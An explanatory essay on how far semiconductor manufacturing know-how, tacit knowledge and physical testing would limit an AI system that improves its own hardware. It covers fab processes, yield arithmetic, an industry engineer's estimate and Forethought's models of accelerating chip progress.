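# How far manufacturing know-how limits an AI system that improves its own hardware

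## How chips are made and improved, and what know-how means

Progress in AI comes partly from better chips, which depend on physics, materials science, circuit design and the practical experience of the people who run chip factories. Much of that experience has never been written down, so an AI system could read everything ever published on chips and still be unable to make one. People disagree about how much this matters. One view is that missing know-how and slow physical tests keep hardware progress near its present pace, however capable the AI. Another is that they slow progress somewhat at first and much less after that. A third is that a capable AI can avoid the problem through software, chip design or a different kind of hardware.

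The question matters most for a self-improving system, meaning one or more AI systems whose work improves the software or hardware that later AI systems run on. A software change can take effect in an afternoon, but a new chip design has to be manufactured in a factory. Most of the disagreement is about that manufacturing step.

### From sand to chip

A chip is a small piece of silicon that carries transistors (electrical switches), often billions of them, and the metal wiring between them. A factory that makes chips is called a fab. According to Intel's *How a Semiconductor Factory Works*, a typical fab has 1,200 production machines, each costing millions of dollars, and the whole fab costs about $10 billion and takes three to five years to build. In the essay *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing*, an engineer at Samsung puts the cost of a cutting-edge fab at $10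 billion to $25 billion.

Chipmaking starts with sand, according to *How are microchips made?* by imec, a Belgian research institute that works with the whole industry. Manufacturers heat the sand in a furnace to get liquid silicon, pull a rotating crystal up to 30 cm across out of the melt, and slice it into thin discs called wafers. Each wafer has room for anywhere from a few dozen to thousands of chips.

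The fab then builds the chips up in layers. The first step is deposition, in which a machine lays a thin film over the wafer, either by letting gases react on its surface or by vaporising a solid and letting it condense there. The next step is lithography, which prints the pattern. A machine coats the wafer with a light-sensitive material called resist, then shines ultraviolet light onto it in the pattern of a stencil called a mask. *6 crucial steps in semiconductor manufacturing* (Li, 2023), a guide from the lithography company ASML, gives wavelengths from 365 nm for simpler chips down to 13.5 nm for the finest details. Printing at 13.5 nm is called extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography. With the usual kind of resist, the light makes the areas it hits soluble, and a chemical developer washes them away.

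Even at this stage, the printed pattern differs from the one on the mask. Engineers therefore distort the mask on purpose so that printing errors cancel the distortion. They work out how much to distort it by combining computer models with measurements from test wafers.

The next step is etching, in which a chemical bath or a reactive gas removes the material that the resist no longer covers. In doping, a machine fires ions into chosen areas of the silicon to change how those areas conduct electricity. Other machines clean the wafer, polish it flat and look for defects, which are often smaller than 10 nm according to KLA, a maker of inspection equipment. The manufacturer repeats this cycle, first to build the transistors and then the wiring. It then tests the finished wafer, saws it into separate chips and packages each chip by mounting it on a base with electrical connections and adding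 a protective cover.

The number of steps in making a chip depends on when the count was made and what counts as a step. Föll, in *5.2.3 Summary to: Chips on Wafers*, a university lecture script with figures from about 2007, gives 400 to 600. KLA gives more than a thousand and Li thousands. Chips have certainly become more complicated. The first integrated circuits took only dozens of steps, as Brian Potter notes in a passage quoted in the practitioner's guide *Semiconductor Fabs I* (2025). But a step also has no fixed definition. Föll counts one trip in and out of a machine as a step. *Semiconductor Fabs I* describes a machine that grows a thin oxide on the wafer, drives nitrogen into it, heats it to keep the nitrogen there and deposits the transistor's gate (the electrode that switches it on and off) on top, all without the wafer leaving the vacuum. That is one step by Föll's definition,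 but someone else might well count it as four.

### Recipes, yield and learning cycles

Every step needs a recipe, which is the machine's settings for pressure, power, gas flows, temperature and time. Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues (2023) report in *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development* that engineers still find these settings by intuition and experience, and often by trial and error. The team works at Lam Research, which makes etching and deposition machines. One experiment costs more than $1,000 in wafer, machine time and microscopy, so an engineer typically tries about a hundred combinations out of possibly many trillions. The full sequence of recipes makes up a manufacturing process, and a generation of such processes is called a process node. Nodes are named after a size, such as 3 nm, that no longer measures any particular part of the chip.

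Yield is the share of chips on a wafer that work. In WikiChip's example, a wafer holds 150 chips and 24 are defective, so the yield is 84%. Yields start much lower on new processes. WikiChip mentions yields under 40% while a fab is bringing up a process, and Föll's script gives 29% as a good value for the start of production.

Making chips is difficult partly because small failure rates compound over many steps. If a chip has probability *p* of coming through each step undamaged, and the *n* steps are independent, its chance of surviving all of them is *p*ⁿ. With 1,000 steps, that is about 37% when *p* is 99.9% and about 90% when *p* is 99.99%. The average number of fatal faults per chip is *n*(1 − *p*), which is one in the first case and a tenth in the second. The yield, or share of chips that survive, is very nearly *e* raised to minus that number. A fab that doubles the number of steps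 therefore has to halve the failure rate of each step to keep the same yield.

In practice, the steps are not independent. The Samsung engineer gives the example of a change of settings at step 50 that causes defects at step 350. The later step's success rate then depends on what happened to the wafer 300 steps earlier. A good test wafer doesn't guarantee good production either, because some failures, according to the same essay, appear only when a fab runs a thousand wafers a day. The formula is therefore a fair guide to how little room there is for error, but it is almost no help in finding errors.

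Engineers need learning cycles for that. In each cycle they change the process, run wafers, measure the result and decide on the next change. A cycle for a single step can be short, since an engineer can etch a hole, look at it under an electron microscope and adjust the recipe. If the fault appears only in the finished chip, each learning cycle lasts at least as long as the fab's cycle time, the time a wafer takes to pass through all the steps, which can be months. A fab can't simply minimize its cycle time, because wafers queue for machines and the easy way to shorten the queues, as EmbeddedRelated points out, is to produce fewer wafers.

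### What goes into a better chip

Hardware progress draws on physical theory, materials, design, equipment and process know-how. An AI that has only read the literature is better prepared for some of these than for others.

Theory explains why doping works. Impurities give silicon extra positive or negative charge carriers, and engineers make transistors by placing regions of the two types next to each other. A well-read AI already knows this from textbooks. Materials science contributed, for example, the high-k dielectric, an insulator that replaced silicon dioxide beneath the transistor's gate. A thicker layer of it gives the gate the same control over the transistor and leaks less current. Intel's *From Sand to Silicon* (2012) shows how the company deposits it one molecular layer at a time. Design determines which circuits a chip contains and where every transistor and wire goes. A chip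 designed for AI arithmetic can do far more of it than a general-purpose chip from the same fab. The clearest example of the need for equipment is the EUV lithography machine, which costs about $300 million and is made only by ASML. An AI that knew how the machine works would still need to obtain one.

Process know-how is all the knowledge, written or not, needed to make a given chip reliably in a given fab. It includes knowing what order to do the steps in, as in Intel's "gate last" technique. Some manufacturing steps run so hot that they could leave transistors with metal gates unstable, so Intel builds a temporary gate, completes the hot steps, then etches the temporary gate away and puts the metal one in its place. Making a chip takes hundreds of steps, and Kiel University's *5.2 Process Integration* calls finding the best combination and sequence an art.

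In practice these inputs overlap. *Semiconductor Fabs I* describes how specialists draft a whole process in simulation software, down to temperatures and gas flows, sometimes without considering whether it can be manufactured. Equipment and process engineers then have to make it work on real machines. An AI trained on published physics could plausibly do a good deal of the drafting, but it is much less clear whether it could do the engineers' work.

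### Knowledge that people do not or cannot tell

Some process know-how is public. The idea behind gate last, for example, now fits into a few lines of a public brochure. The troublesome part is tacit knowledge, which people use but have not written down or cannot fully put into words. The term goes back to the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who started from the observation that "we can know more than we can tell". His example was a familiar face, which people can pick out among a million others, usually without being able to say how. Thornton (2013), in *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, points out that the slogan leaves open whether "cannot tell" means not all at once or not ever, a distinction that matters a great deal for a machine that has to learn a trade.

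The sociologist Harry Collins, in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, sorts tacit knowledge by why it has stayed tacit. Relational tacit knowledge is tacit "for no deep reason". Somebody could write it down, but nobody has, often because the person who knows it does not realise that others need to be told. Fabs have plenty of this knowledge. Some unusual machines have only a handful of specialists at the manufacturer, according to *Semiconductor Fabs I*, and when the manufacturer drops support for one, a fab may be left hoping to get contact details for former employees.

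Somatic tacit knowledge is held in the body, like the ability to ride a bicycle. It probably matters in fewer places in a modern fab than one might think, because machines carry and process the wafers while people mostly maintain and repair the machines. An example would be a technician's feel for whether a seal has gone in properly.

Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and people acquire it by living and working there. Collins gives the example of a master baker. Machines can do much of the baking, but they can't judge how far a loaf may vary and still be acceptable. Process engineers seem to make similar judgements when they decide which odd measurements justify halting production. Collins holds that people could in principle make relational and somatic knowledge explicit, but that they won't be able to do this with collective knowledge "as far as we can foresee". On this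 account, most skilled work involves all three kinds, so a whole job shouldn't be classified as just one.

Records would supply a lot of the relational knowledge, and where they ran out, an AI could ask people, provided that it knew what to ask. Records also go out of date. Hu, Marandi and Modarres (2026), in *DML–LLM Hybrid Architecture for Fault Detection and Diagnosis in Sensor-Rich Industrial Systems*, mention that machines in a fab age, processes drift and engineers update recipes frequently. They also list inspection images, defect maps, vibration and sound among the data that modern fabs collect. Such sensors cover some of technicians' bodily knowledge, so if a technician can hear that a pump is failing, a microphone may well pick it up too.

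A machine could also learn from its own trials, and it need not do the task the way humans do. Polanyi's formula for staying upright on a bicycle is to steer into a curve whose radius is proportional to the square of the speed divided by the angle of imbalance. No human rides by that formula, but Collins, in a passage that Thornton quotes, suggests that a robot with faster reactions might. Thornton objects that we could learn something about cycling from the robot but nothing about what the cyclist knows, which remains as tacit as it was. This seems right as philosophy, but it rather helps the machine's case when it comes to chips. A fab needs wafers that are made correctly, and a system that makes them by its own method has replaced the engineer's knowledge without acquiring it.

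Collective knowledge is harder to acquire. In *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, Collins and Thorne (2026) argue that new scientific knowledge takes shape mainly in talk within closed groups of experts, and that only some of it is ever written down. They say language models cannot, or currently do not, have access to that talk. In their main example, Collins sent a paper from the fringe of gravitational-wave physics to a small group of physicists in the field. One of them called it professionally done, but they chose not to study it, either because they had never heard of the journal or the author or because they recognised a familiar type of crank argument. A reader with only the text would have struggled to tell that the paper could be ignored.

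That argument is persuasive about the frontier of a science, but it applies only partly to fabs. Models may also be able to learn in ways they currently do not. A chip company could, for example, record its engineers' meetings and give a model the recordings. Collins (2024), in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, allows that models which understood speech and recognised objects well enough might acquire an equivalent of the socialisation that children get in a family. Collins and Thorne also expect machines to be useful in hypernormal science, where everybody agrees on the procedures and progress means solving large numbers of set puzzles. Tuning one recipe to a fixed target looks a lot like this kind of work, more so than deciding which of a dozen problems in a new process to tackle first.

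Turner (2013) raises a more basic doubt in *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge*, arguing that Collins's evidence for collective knowledge shows only facts about people interacting. If Turner is right, newcomers learn from a community through particular conversations and demonstrations, which a company could in principle capture.

For AI, it is more useful to separate trade secrets from tacit knowledge, because a secret may be written down in full. People often group the two, and Collins does so deliberately, classing secrets as relational tacit knowledge because in both cases an outsider needs contact with someone who knows. *Semiconductor Fabs I*, for example, blanks out the names of certain process chemicals, which some supplier and some fab presumably have on file. An AI working inside such a company could read the file right away, while one outside would have to rediscover the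 names or get them from somebody.

Facts that nobody knows yet are a separate problem, because no file or interview contains them. Collins studied scientists who were copying a new type of laser and found that they had built in a short electrical lead without knowing that its length mattered. Thornton doubts that this was knowledge at all, since nobody seems to have had it. Much of what a fab needs to learn for its next node is of this kind, such as which interactions among a thousand steps will ruin the chip. Experiments can supply it, as could simulation if it ever becomes accurate enough. Even veteran engineers would have to run wafers to find it out, so it is misleading to call it tacit knowledge, which suggests that they could already explain it with enough patience. Running wafers takes machines and months of time, which an AI system could lack even if it knew everything that anyone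 now knows.

### Better chips and more chips

AI could contribute to its own progress through several feedback loops. In the software loop, AI improves the algorithms and training used to build AI, and the resulting AI improves them further. In the chip technology loop, AI improves the quality of chips, which run better AI, which improves chips further. In the chip production loop, AI and robots make more chips and fabs, which support more AI and robots.

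A better chip does more computation for the same money or energy, while more chips means a greater number of the kind that fabs can already make. Know-how matters to both, but in different ways. A company that only wants more chips can copy a process that works. Intel took this to an extreme with Copy Exactly, a method that keeps machines and settings identical from fab to fab. A company copying a process will mostly be short of equipment, buildings and time, whereas one that wants better chips needs some facts that nobody has found yet. Raising yield, the share of chips that work, from 37% to 90% gives a fab nearly two and a half times as many working chips without making any of them faster, but engineers achieve it through the same learning cycles that they need for a new node.

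## The view that know-how and physical testing keep hardware progress near its present pace

People can hold this view and still expect AI to become extremely capable. They doubt that it would greatly speed up the work after a chip is designed, which includes building a fab, equipping it and finding out why the first chips fail.

TSMC, the leading chip manufacturer, expects two to three years to pass between its current full node and the next. On the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said that the company began making 2 nm chips in volume at the end of 2025 and will begin volume production of its next full node, A14, in 2028. TSMC expects A14 chips to run 10% to 15% faster at the same power, or to use 25% to 30% less power at the same speed. According to the view in this section, even a very capable AI would do little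 to shorten the time between nodes.

### Years between improvements

This objection is older than today's language models. Sceptics raised it in early forum debates about "foom", the idea that an AI could improve itself to far beyond human ability almost overnight. They argued that an AI might design a better processor quickly, but humans would then have to manufacture it, and years would pass before the AI could run on it. The rest of the world would also be improving during those years.

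The sceptics added that an AI that had designed an automated chip factory would still be far from having one. The factory would need robots, machine tools and much else besides chips, and even a superhuman AI would make expensive mistakes about details it had no way to know. Their opponents conceded that if current hardware can't run software capable of designing a fully automated factory, humans will stay in the production chain for as many hardware generations as it takes to build hardware that does, plus one more. But they expected the early gains to come from software, so the AI would already be far more capable when it turned to hardware.

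Suppose one round of hardware improvement takes time *T*, and a fraction *f* of it is office work (analysis, design, planning) that AI does *s* times faster. The round then takes *T*(1 − *f* + *f*/*s*). If office work is half of the total and AI does it ten times faster, rounds come about 1.8 times as fast. With infinitely fast AI, they would come only twice as fast. So the argument depends on how large the physical share is and whether AI could shrink it too.

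### A fab engineer's estimate

The most detailed recent case for this view is *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing*, by an engineer who has spent more than three years building and deploying AI in semiconductor fabs. The engineer supposes that artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives tomorrow, meaning AI that does all digital white-collar work at ten times human speed. The engineer even allows that AGI might do the work of process, equipment and yield engineers 100 to 1,000 times faster.

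Leading-edge fabs have historically needed one to two years to raise yield by running wafers, analysing the failures, adjusting the process and running wafers again. On this view, AI would speed up the analysis but would still need results from failed wafers. Steps far apart in the process affect each other in ways that current models don't fully capture, and contamination, drifting equipment and uneven materials may combine to cause a single defect. Some faults appear only in volume production, so a perfect test batch doesn't rule them out.

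Other faults leave no trace in the data because no sensor in the fab picks up the relevant signal. This may be the engineer's best point, since greater intelligence doesn't directly help when nobody has taken the measurements. An AI could suggest a new sensor, but it would first need some idea of what to look for, which usually takes a trial. The engineer doubts that simulation could replace these trials. At 3 nm, effects such as quantum tunnelling, in which electrons leak through barriers, are hard to simulate, and nobody can simulate a type of defect that they don't yet know exists.

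Equipment also limits hardware progress. ASML, the only maker of EUV machines, depends on suppliers who grind optics and build components at their own pace. Even if AI took over all of ASML's planning, those suppliers would still need time to expand.

Finally, some waiting is hard to avoid. Concrete often takes about a month to reach full strength. New equipment has to run for weeks or months before certain faults show up. The engineer estimates that building a fab takes 18 to 38 months, depending on the country, and thinks that better scheduling by AGI would save three to six months.

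The engineer therefore estimates that AGI would raise the growth rate of chip manufacturing by 20% to 30% over the next two to three years. The industry association SEMI projects that capacity for advanced chips (7 nm and below) will grow 14% a year. With that as the baseline, the rate with AGI would be 16.8% to 18.2%. Over three years, advanced capacity would grow 1.48-fold without AGI and about 1.59- to 1.65-fold with it, so AGI would leave the world with roughly 8% to 11% more.

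The engineer calls the figure a guess, based on personal experience and on reading about how fast fabs have expanded. The engineer says they are 70% to 80% confident in the analysis of the bottlenecks and much less confident in the assumptions about AGI. Companies keep private much of the information needed for a better estimate. The engineer also used Claude Sonnet 4.5 heavily in research and writing, and the forum LessWrong put a notice against work that relies on language models at the top of its copy. The essay gives ASML's output as about 65 EUV machines a quarter in one place and 65 a year in another, and only the yearly figure is plausible. The description of life in a fab therefore deserves more trust than the numbers do.

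The formula above gives a rough check on the estimate. If AI works ten times faster, a speed-up of 1.2 to 1.3 implies that office work takes 19% to 26% of the time. The engineer did not derive the figure this way, but that share seems believable for an industry that spends so much time waiting for buildings, machines and wafers. With that share, making the AI even faster would add little, because infinitely fast office work would raise the speed-up only to between 1.23 and 1.34.

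The formula's weak point is that it holds the amount of physical work fixed. The engineer accepts that AGI could "dramatically speed up the analysis and learning from each iteration", and an AI that learned more from each run would presumably need fewer runs. Wei told analysts that a new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two to ramp up to full production. If AI halved the ramp-up time by needing half as many learning cycles, the total would fall from 3–5 years to 2.5–4 years. Saving three to six months of construction as well would make the whole process about 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast, which is somewhat above the engineer's estimate but not explosive.

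The estimate also covers only the number of chips, not their quality. The argument about yield applies to better chips too, because every new node needs its own wafer runs. The arguments about concrete and equipment apply less well, since a company can develop a new process in one fab before it builds others. The engineer also explicitly leaves open that AI could improve itself quickly through better algorithms, so someone could accept the entire essay and still expect very fast AI progress.

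### Missing know-how or missing time

Tacit knowledge plays a small part in the engineer's argument. The essay assumes that AI can replace process engineers, and concludes that manufacturing time, construction and equipment limit progress, not engineering ability. Others in the industry put more weight on know-how.

When Elon Musk raised the idea of a giant fab for Tesla, Jensen Huang, the head of the chip designer Nvidia, warned that "the engineering, the science, and the artistry" of TSMC's work are extremely hard, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk says Terafab chip fab may be the only answer*. Asked about the same plan, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, gave his figures for building and ramping up a fab and added "No shortcuts." Neither was talking about AGI, and Wei has an obvious interest in discouraging competitors. But TSMC's own choices fit what he said. The company gives its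 newest node priority on its land in Taiwan because production there needs "tight integration with R&D operations", which suggests that much of the knowledge is hard to transfer in a file.

The makers of equipment depend on specialists too. Dylan Patel, of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in March 2026 that making the mirrors for EUV machines is "quite artisanal". He guessed that the optics company Carl Zeiss has fewer than a thousand people doing this work, all so specialised that nobody could train replacements quickly. He expects ASML to make only a little over 100 EUV machines a year by the end of the decade.

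*Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production*, by Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt, supports a limit of this kind. It finds that shortages of skilled people make it unlikely that manufacturing growth alone will bring cumulative computing capacity above 10³⁶ operations by 2034, though it still considers a significant expansion plausible. The finding fits this view slightly awkwardly, because a capable AI might relieve a shortage of skilled people, unless it can't acquire the skills or can't use them without hands.

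The Samsung engineer thinks that even people to do the physical work are easy to find. Entry-level technician courses take eight to ten weeks and a full qualification about two years, and AI could improve the teaching. But *Strengthening the U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Workforce*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes production-line roles in which the bottleneck is often skill at the particular job, not just formal education. If so, shorter courses would help less than the engineer hopes, because people would still have to learn that skill at work.

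### Why robots might not help much

The engineer thinks that even if AI came with capable humanoid robots, they would change little, and considers such robots very unlikely within ten years of ordinary human research. The purpose-built machines that already handle the wafers are more reliable than a humanoid would be and don't contaminate the cleanroom, so the robots would be left with maintenance and repair. A robot that confused two similar seals during this work could cause enormous losses, so fabs would want months of testing before they trusted it. Even perfectly reliable robots might add less than one per cent to production, by reducing scrap and improving yield.

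That seems reasonable for a fab that is already running, but less convincing for building new fabs and for the factories that supply them, where people still do a lot of the physical work. Robots that were good enough could make a big difference there.

Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* gives reasons to think that robots will take a while to learn to handle objects. One reason is that no record of physical handling compares with the enormous stock of text that language models learned from. Robots can practise, but practice is slow and failures are expensive. AI researchers could design better learning algorithms and simulations, but they would still need real robots to test the improvements.

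The other reason is that robot hardware falls short of the human hand. An average man can lift 20 kg or more with each hand, while the hand of NASA's Robonaut 2 could carry 9 kg and the Shadow dexterous hand, a leading five-fingered model, carries 4 kg. A human hand has around 17,000 touch receptors, while the magazine cites one robot hand with 17 touch sensors and another with 94. These figures will go out of date, and a robot may not need anything like 17,000 sensors to fit a seal. But closing the gap means inventing new materials, and the magazine describes projects funded by ARIA, a British research agency, on electronic skin, artificial muscles and replacements for gearboxes. AI could suggest where to put the sensors in a skin, but somebody would still have to test whether the skin survives a month of heavy use. Robots therefore need slow physical testing just as chips do, and an AI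 that counted on robots to speed up its chip experiments would first have to wait for experiments on the robots.

One reader objected that humans can operate an unfamiliar robot by remote control after a few hours of practice, and that an AI that couldn't do the same would hardly count as superintelligent. This is a good answer to the concern about a shortage of data. It is a weaker answer to the concern about robots' weak grip and poor touch, although human operators work under the same limits and can still do useful work.

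A similar dispute arose over Leopold Aschenbrenner's forecasts of superhuman AI. Nautilus' *A Reality Check on Superhuman AI* objected that AI lacks the tacit knowledge stored in people's brains, and that "a computer can't learn from what isn't there." Aschenbrenner's answer was to send out robots to gather new data. The critic asked where the robots would come from, and Aschenbrenner expected AI to "solve robotics". AI would then need robots to gather data and data to build the robots. Crude robots could collect the data for better ones, but this would take time.

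### Faster growth in AI chips than in chip capacity

The main objection to the engineer's 14% estimate is that it covers all advanced chips, including those for phones and laptops, rather than AI chips alone. Production of AI chips has grown much faster. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* estimates that it roughly doubles every year, based on Nvidia's data-centre revenue, which more than doubled in each of three years. Revenue is an imperfect measure of chip production because prices change, but no plausible correction would bring the figure down to 14%.

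Both growth rates can be right because AI chips started from a small share. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips used only about 12% of advanced logic dies (the pieces of silicon that do the computing) in 2025. They used over 90% of the high-bandwidth memory and of the advanced packaging that joins memory to logic, so those were the main bottlenecks. If AI chips start at 12% of logic-die production and the total grows 14% a year, AI chip output can double annually for almost four years before it takes up all production. At the engineer's most optimistic rate of 18.2%, it could do so for about three months longer. In the near term, then, the amount of capacity AI can take from other products matters far more than how much AGI speeds up the building of fabs.

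Patel thinks this reserve is already gone. He says the phone and PC industries have no more capacity to give up, and that Nvidia has become TSMC's largest customer. This is hard to reconcile with a share of 12%, even allowing for growth since 2025. He also expects Apple to take a shrinking share of TSMC's newest nodes in the coming years, so some of the reserve probably remains. TSMC is finding more capacity in other ways, such as by converting 5 nm machines to make 3 nm chips.

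The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats limits on chip production as significant but unlikely to stop the largest models from scaling at current rates before 2030, provided that investment continues. One reason is that a single AI company can buy a larger share of the chips that exist. This doesn't contradict the engineer's estimate, which concerns total capacity, but it does mean that slow growth in fabs could take several years to slow AI down, and those years might matter most.

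After that, the disagreement is about whether AI can speed up the fabs. 80,000 Hours expects AI companies to put hundreds of millions of AI workers and trillions of dollars of investment into chip production, and thinks production would probably accelerate. It acknowledges in a note that scaling gets harder as the quantities grow. AI data centres now use about 1% of electricity, and if their use kept doubling, the world would soon have to add more than its entire current generating capacity every year.

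### What would change the engineer's mind

The engineer lists five developments that would count against the estimate:

- simulations that predict yield without wafer runs
- an increase in ASML's output from about 65 to more than 200 EUV machines a year within two years
- concrete that reaches full strength in hours
- a different way of printing chips that avoids EUV and scales quickly
- examples from other industries, such as aerospace or pharmaceuticals, where automation removed the need for physical trial and error

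The engineer currently sees no plausible path to any of them.

Some of these requirements are stricter than necessary. AI could beat the estimate by needing far fewer wafer runs, even if it still needed some. Faster construction would help little, because a long construction time delays new capacity without limiting how much can arrive at once. A company with enough money could start ten fabs in the same month, but it would then need machines for all ten.

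That makes ASML's output the most informative item on the list. The engineer says that a jump to 200 machines would show that manufacturing bottlenecks are mainly organisational rather than physical. Patel's account suggests that they are already partly organisational. He says ASML and Zeiss have not tried to expand massively because they don't believe the forecasts of demand for AI chips and remember earlier booms that ended badly. Large advance orders might change their minds much faster than any AI could improve their mirrors. Patel also expects a long lag once they do try, because the machine's thousands of suppliers would each have to expand too.

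## The view that missing know-how only delays a capable AI

On one view, AI will take over chipmakers' research even though they hold a great deal of unwritten knowledge. AI will learn chipmaking later than programming because the know-how is harder to get at, but once it has caught up, chips will improve faster and faster. Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill set out a detailed version of this view in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI improves AI so quickly that its capabilities rise sharply.

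### Why chip research comes later

Forethought expects AI to automate software research first, chip research next, and the building and running of fabs last. AI labs do their own software research, entirely on computers, so they can observe the work and generate their own training data. Chip researchers work for other companies and often pass their specialised knowledge from master to apprentice, which makes it hard to collect as data. Their tasks are also more varied, and an AI can't easily check its own work on them because testing a new process requires a physical experiment.

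All of these are reasons to expect a delay, but none implies that AI could never do the work. Forethought doesn't estimate how long the delay would be, so its argument is compatible with one year or ten.

It does estimate the lags that would remain once AI was doing the research. Training a new leading AI model takes about three months. Putting a better chip technology into fabs takes months, and making a stock of the new chips takes many more. Building new fabs takes years. The lag also varies within chip research. Fabs can often start making a new Nvidia design right away, but they can't use an improvement to ASML's EUV machines until ASML has built the new machines and the fabs have installed them. Basic materials science can take even longer.

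Forethought doesn't expect the slowest parts to hold everything back, because AI would automate the quick parts first and the resulting better AI would help shorten the other lags. Forethought also thinks chip design and ASML's research contribute more to progress than basic materials science does. That may be true on average, but a node that depends on a new insulator still can't be produced until the insulator is available.

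How much the delay matters depends partly on how far software progresses in the meantime. In Forethought's "rapid" scenario, software progress alone makes AI capable enough within months to shorten the hardware lags before that progress runs out. In the "bumpy" scenario, software progress stalls earlier, and hardware progress then starts slowly. In the "gradual" scenario, progress starts at about the pace of 2020–2024, accelerates only once AI and robots are also building fabs, and eventually becomes extremely fast. Missing know-how would matter little in the rapid scenario, but it could determine what happens for years in the other two.

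### Whether each improvement brings the next one sooner

Better chips run more AI, which does more chip research, but progress won't necessarily accelerate, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last. A companion note, *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), compares the two effects using *r*, the number of times output doubles when the total research input so far doubles. Each doubling of output takes less time than the one before if *r* is above 1, and more time if it is below 1.

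Their example is human population growth, which also sped itself up, because more people grew more food and had more ideas about farming. The population took 1,100 years to double from 200 million to 400 million, but only 40 years to double from 3.2 billion to 6.4 billion.

For chips, the output is computation per dollar. Davidson's earlier report for the funder Open Philanthropy suggests that *r* has recently been about 5, meaning that each doubling of all the inputs to hardware research has led to roughly five doublings of computation per dollar. Those inputs include wafers and machine time as well as thinking, and AI directly supplies only the thinking.

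Suppose that a year's research effort follows a Cobb-Douglas function, *E* = *C*ᵅ × *X*¹⁻ᵅ, where *C* is the amount of thinking, *X* is the amount of experimenting, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much thinking matters. Doubling *C* while *X* stays the same multiplies effort by 2ᵅ. Since each doubling of effort brings five doublings of output, doubling the thinking brings 5α doublings of output. Progress therefore accelerates on thinking alone if 5α is above 1, or α is above 0.2.

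Following the loop through one turn is another way to find the threshold. If *r* is 5 for all inputs, each doubling of computation per dollar takes 2^0.2 times as much effort as the last, or about 15% more. But after each doubling the same money buys twice as much AI thinking, which supplies 2^α times as much effort a year. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(0.2 − α) times as long as the one before, so doublings speed up if α is above 0.2. Each takes about three-quarters as long as the last if α is 0.6, and 7% longer if α is 0.1.

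Davidson and colleagues assume that thinking makes up 60% of the input, which gives an *r* of 3 for thinking alone. They double it to 6 because better chips also let developers train more capable models, which do better research as well as more of it. They then lower it to about 4 because the easiest improvements go first, and lower it again in deference to experts who think the current kind of chip is near its limits. They still expect *r* to be comfortably above 1, and put the chance that the chip technology loop would accelerate by itself at roughly 65%. They call the note rough. They also set aside regulation and other human obstacles, so the probability of acceleration in the real world is lower.

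The margin for error is large if the 60% is right. With α at 0.6 and no bonus for more capable models, acceleration would continue until the returns to all inputs fell from 5 to about 1.7. If α were only 0.25, acceleration would stop once they fell to 4.

Forethought estimates that the loop could improve chips about a hundredfold within the current paradigm, and about a millionfold in all if they approached Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed for ordinary, irreversible computation. Reversible computing might allow further gains.

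The formula eventually predicts implausibly fast progress. Suppose the first doubling takes two years, α is 0.6 and *r* for all inputs stays at 5. The first hundredfold improvement then takes about seven years, compared with 13 at a steady pace. The remaining factor of 10,000 would take only about 15 more months, an average of one doubling every five weeks, but a wafer can take months just to get through a fab. So if the loop did accelerate, the lags would soon limit its speed, and it could accelerate further only if AI shortened them.

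### When thinking outruns experiments

In a fab, thinking and experiments may be poor substitutes for each other, in which case whichever is scarcer limits progress. The Cobb-Douglas function instead lets more thinking make up for a fixed number of experiments without limit, so a thousand times as much thinking always brings a lot more progress.

Economists measure how easily thinking can replace experiments with the elasticity of substitution, σ. A value of 1 gives the Cobb-Douglas function, and a value of 0 means that thinking is useless without a matching number of experiments. The general formula is *E* = (α*C*^ρ + (1 − α)*X*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ. The table uses this formula, with α = 0.6 and a fixed number of experiments, to show the factor by which yearly research effort would grow. The values of σ are illustrative.

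| Increase in thinking | σ = 1 | σ = 0.8 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 4.0 | 3.4 | 2.2 | 1 |
| 1,000 times | 63 | 15 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 39 | 2.5 | 1 |

The σ = 0.5 column repeats the earlier calculation for office and physical work, in which infinitely fast AI removes only the office share of the time. The two camps can therefore use the same equation and disagree about the value of σ. Someone who thinks analysis and wafer runs take turns gets a speed-up of at most 2.5, even with thinking at 60% of the input, while someone who thinks better analysis can replace many wafer runs gets a much larger speed-up.

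A low σ also undermines the threshold of 0.2, because extra thinking matters less as thinking becomes plentiful. Progress stops accelerating once thinking has grown about sixfold relative to experiments if σ is 0.5, or about 1,300-fold if σ is 0.8. Nobody should be confident which value is closer to the truth for chips, and the 65% estimate depends heavily on it.

A shortage of workers can limit chip production even when labour is a small share of the cost. By one estimate, labour is only 20% to 30% of the cost of a modern fab. But in a Cobb-Douglas production function, an input's share of the cost equals its exponent, however scarce the input is. If labour's share is 25% and the workforce is fixed, each new machine adds less output than the last, while old machines keep wearing out. Eventually all investment goes into replacing them. From then on, output can grow only if the workforce does,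 although labour's share of the cost has stayed at 25%.

That example is about making chips, where AI would need robots for much of the labour. The figure is also a poor guide to α in research, since it includes people who operate and repair machines. If α in research were 0.25, it would be just above the threshold, and each doubling would take only about 3% less time than the one before.

However, the number of experiments need not stay fixed. A richer economy can pay for more test wafers and machines, and progress in one field can help research in another. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes both effects in a growth model with several research sectors. Growth becomes explosive if the two effects together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. In a simple simulation where AI automates all of software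 research and just 5% of the work in other sectors, the model reaches a singularity within six years, meaning that growth in the equations becomes infinite. In reality, some limit outside the model would take over.

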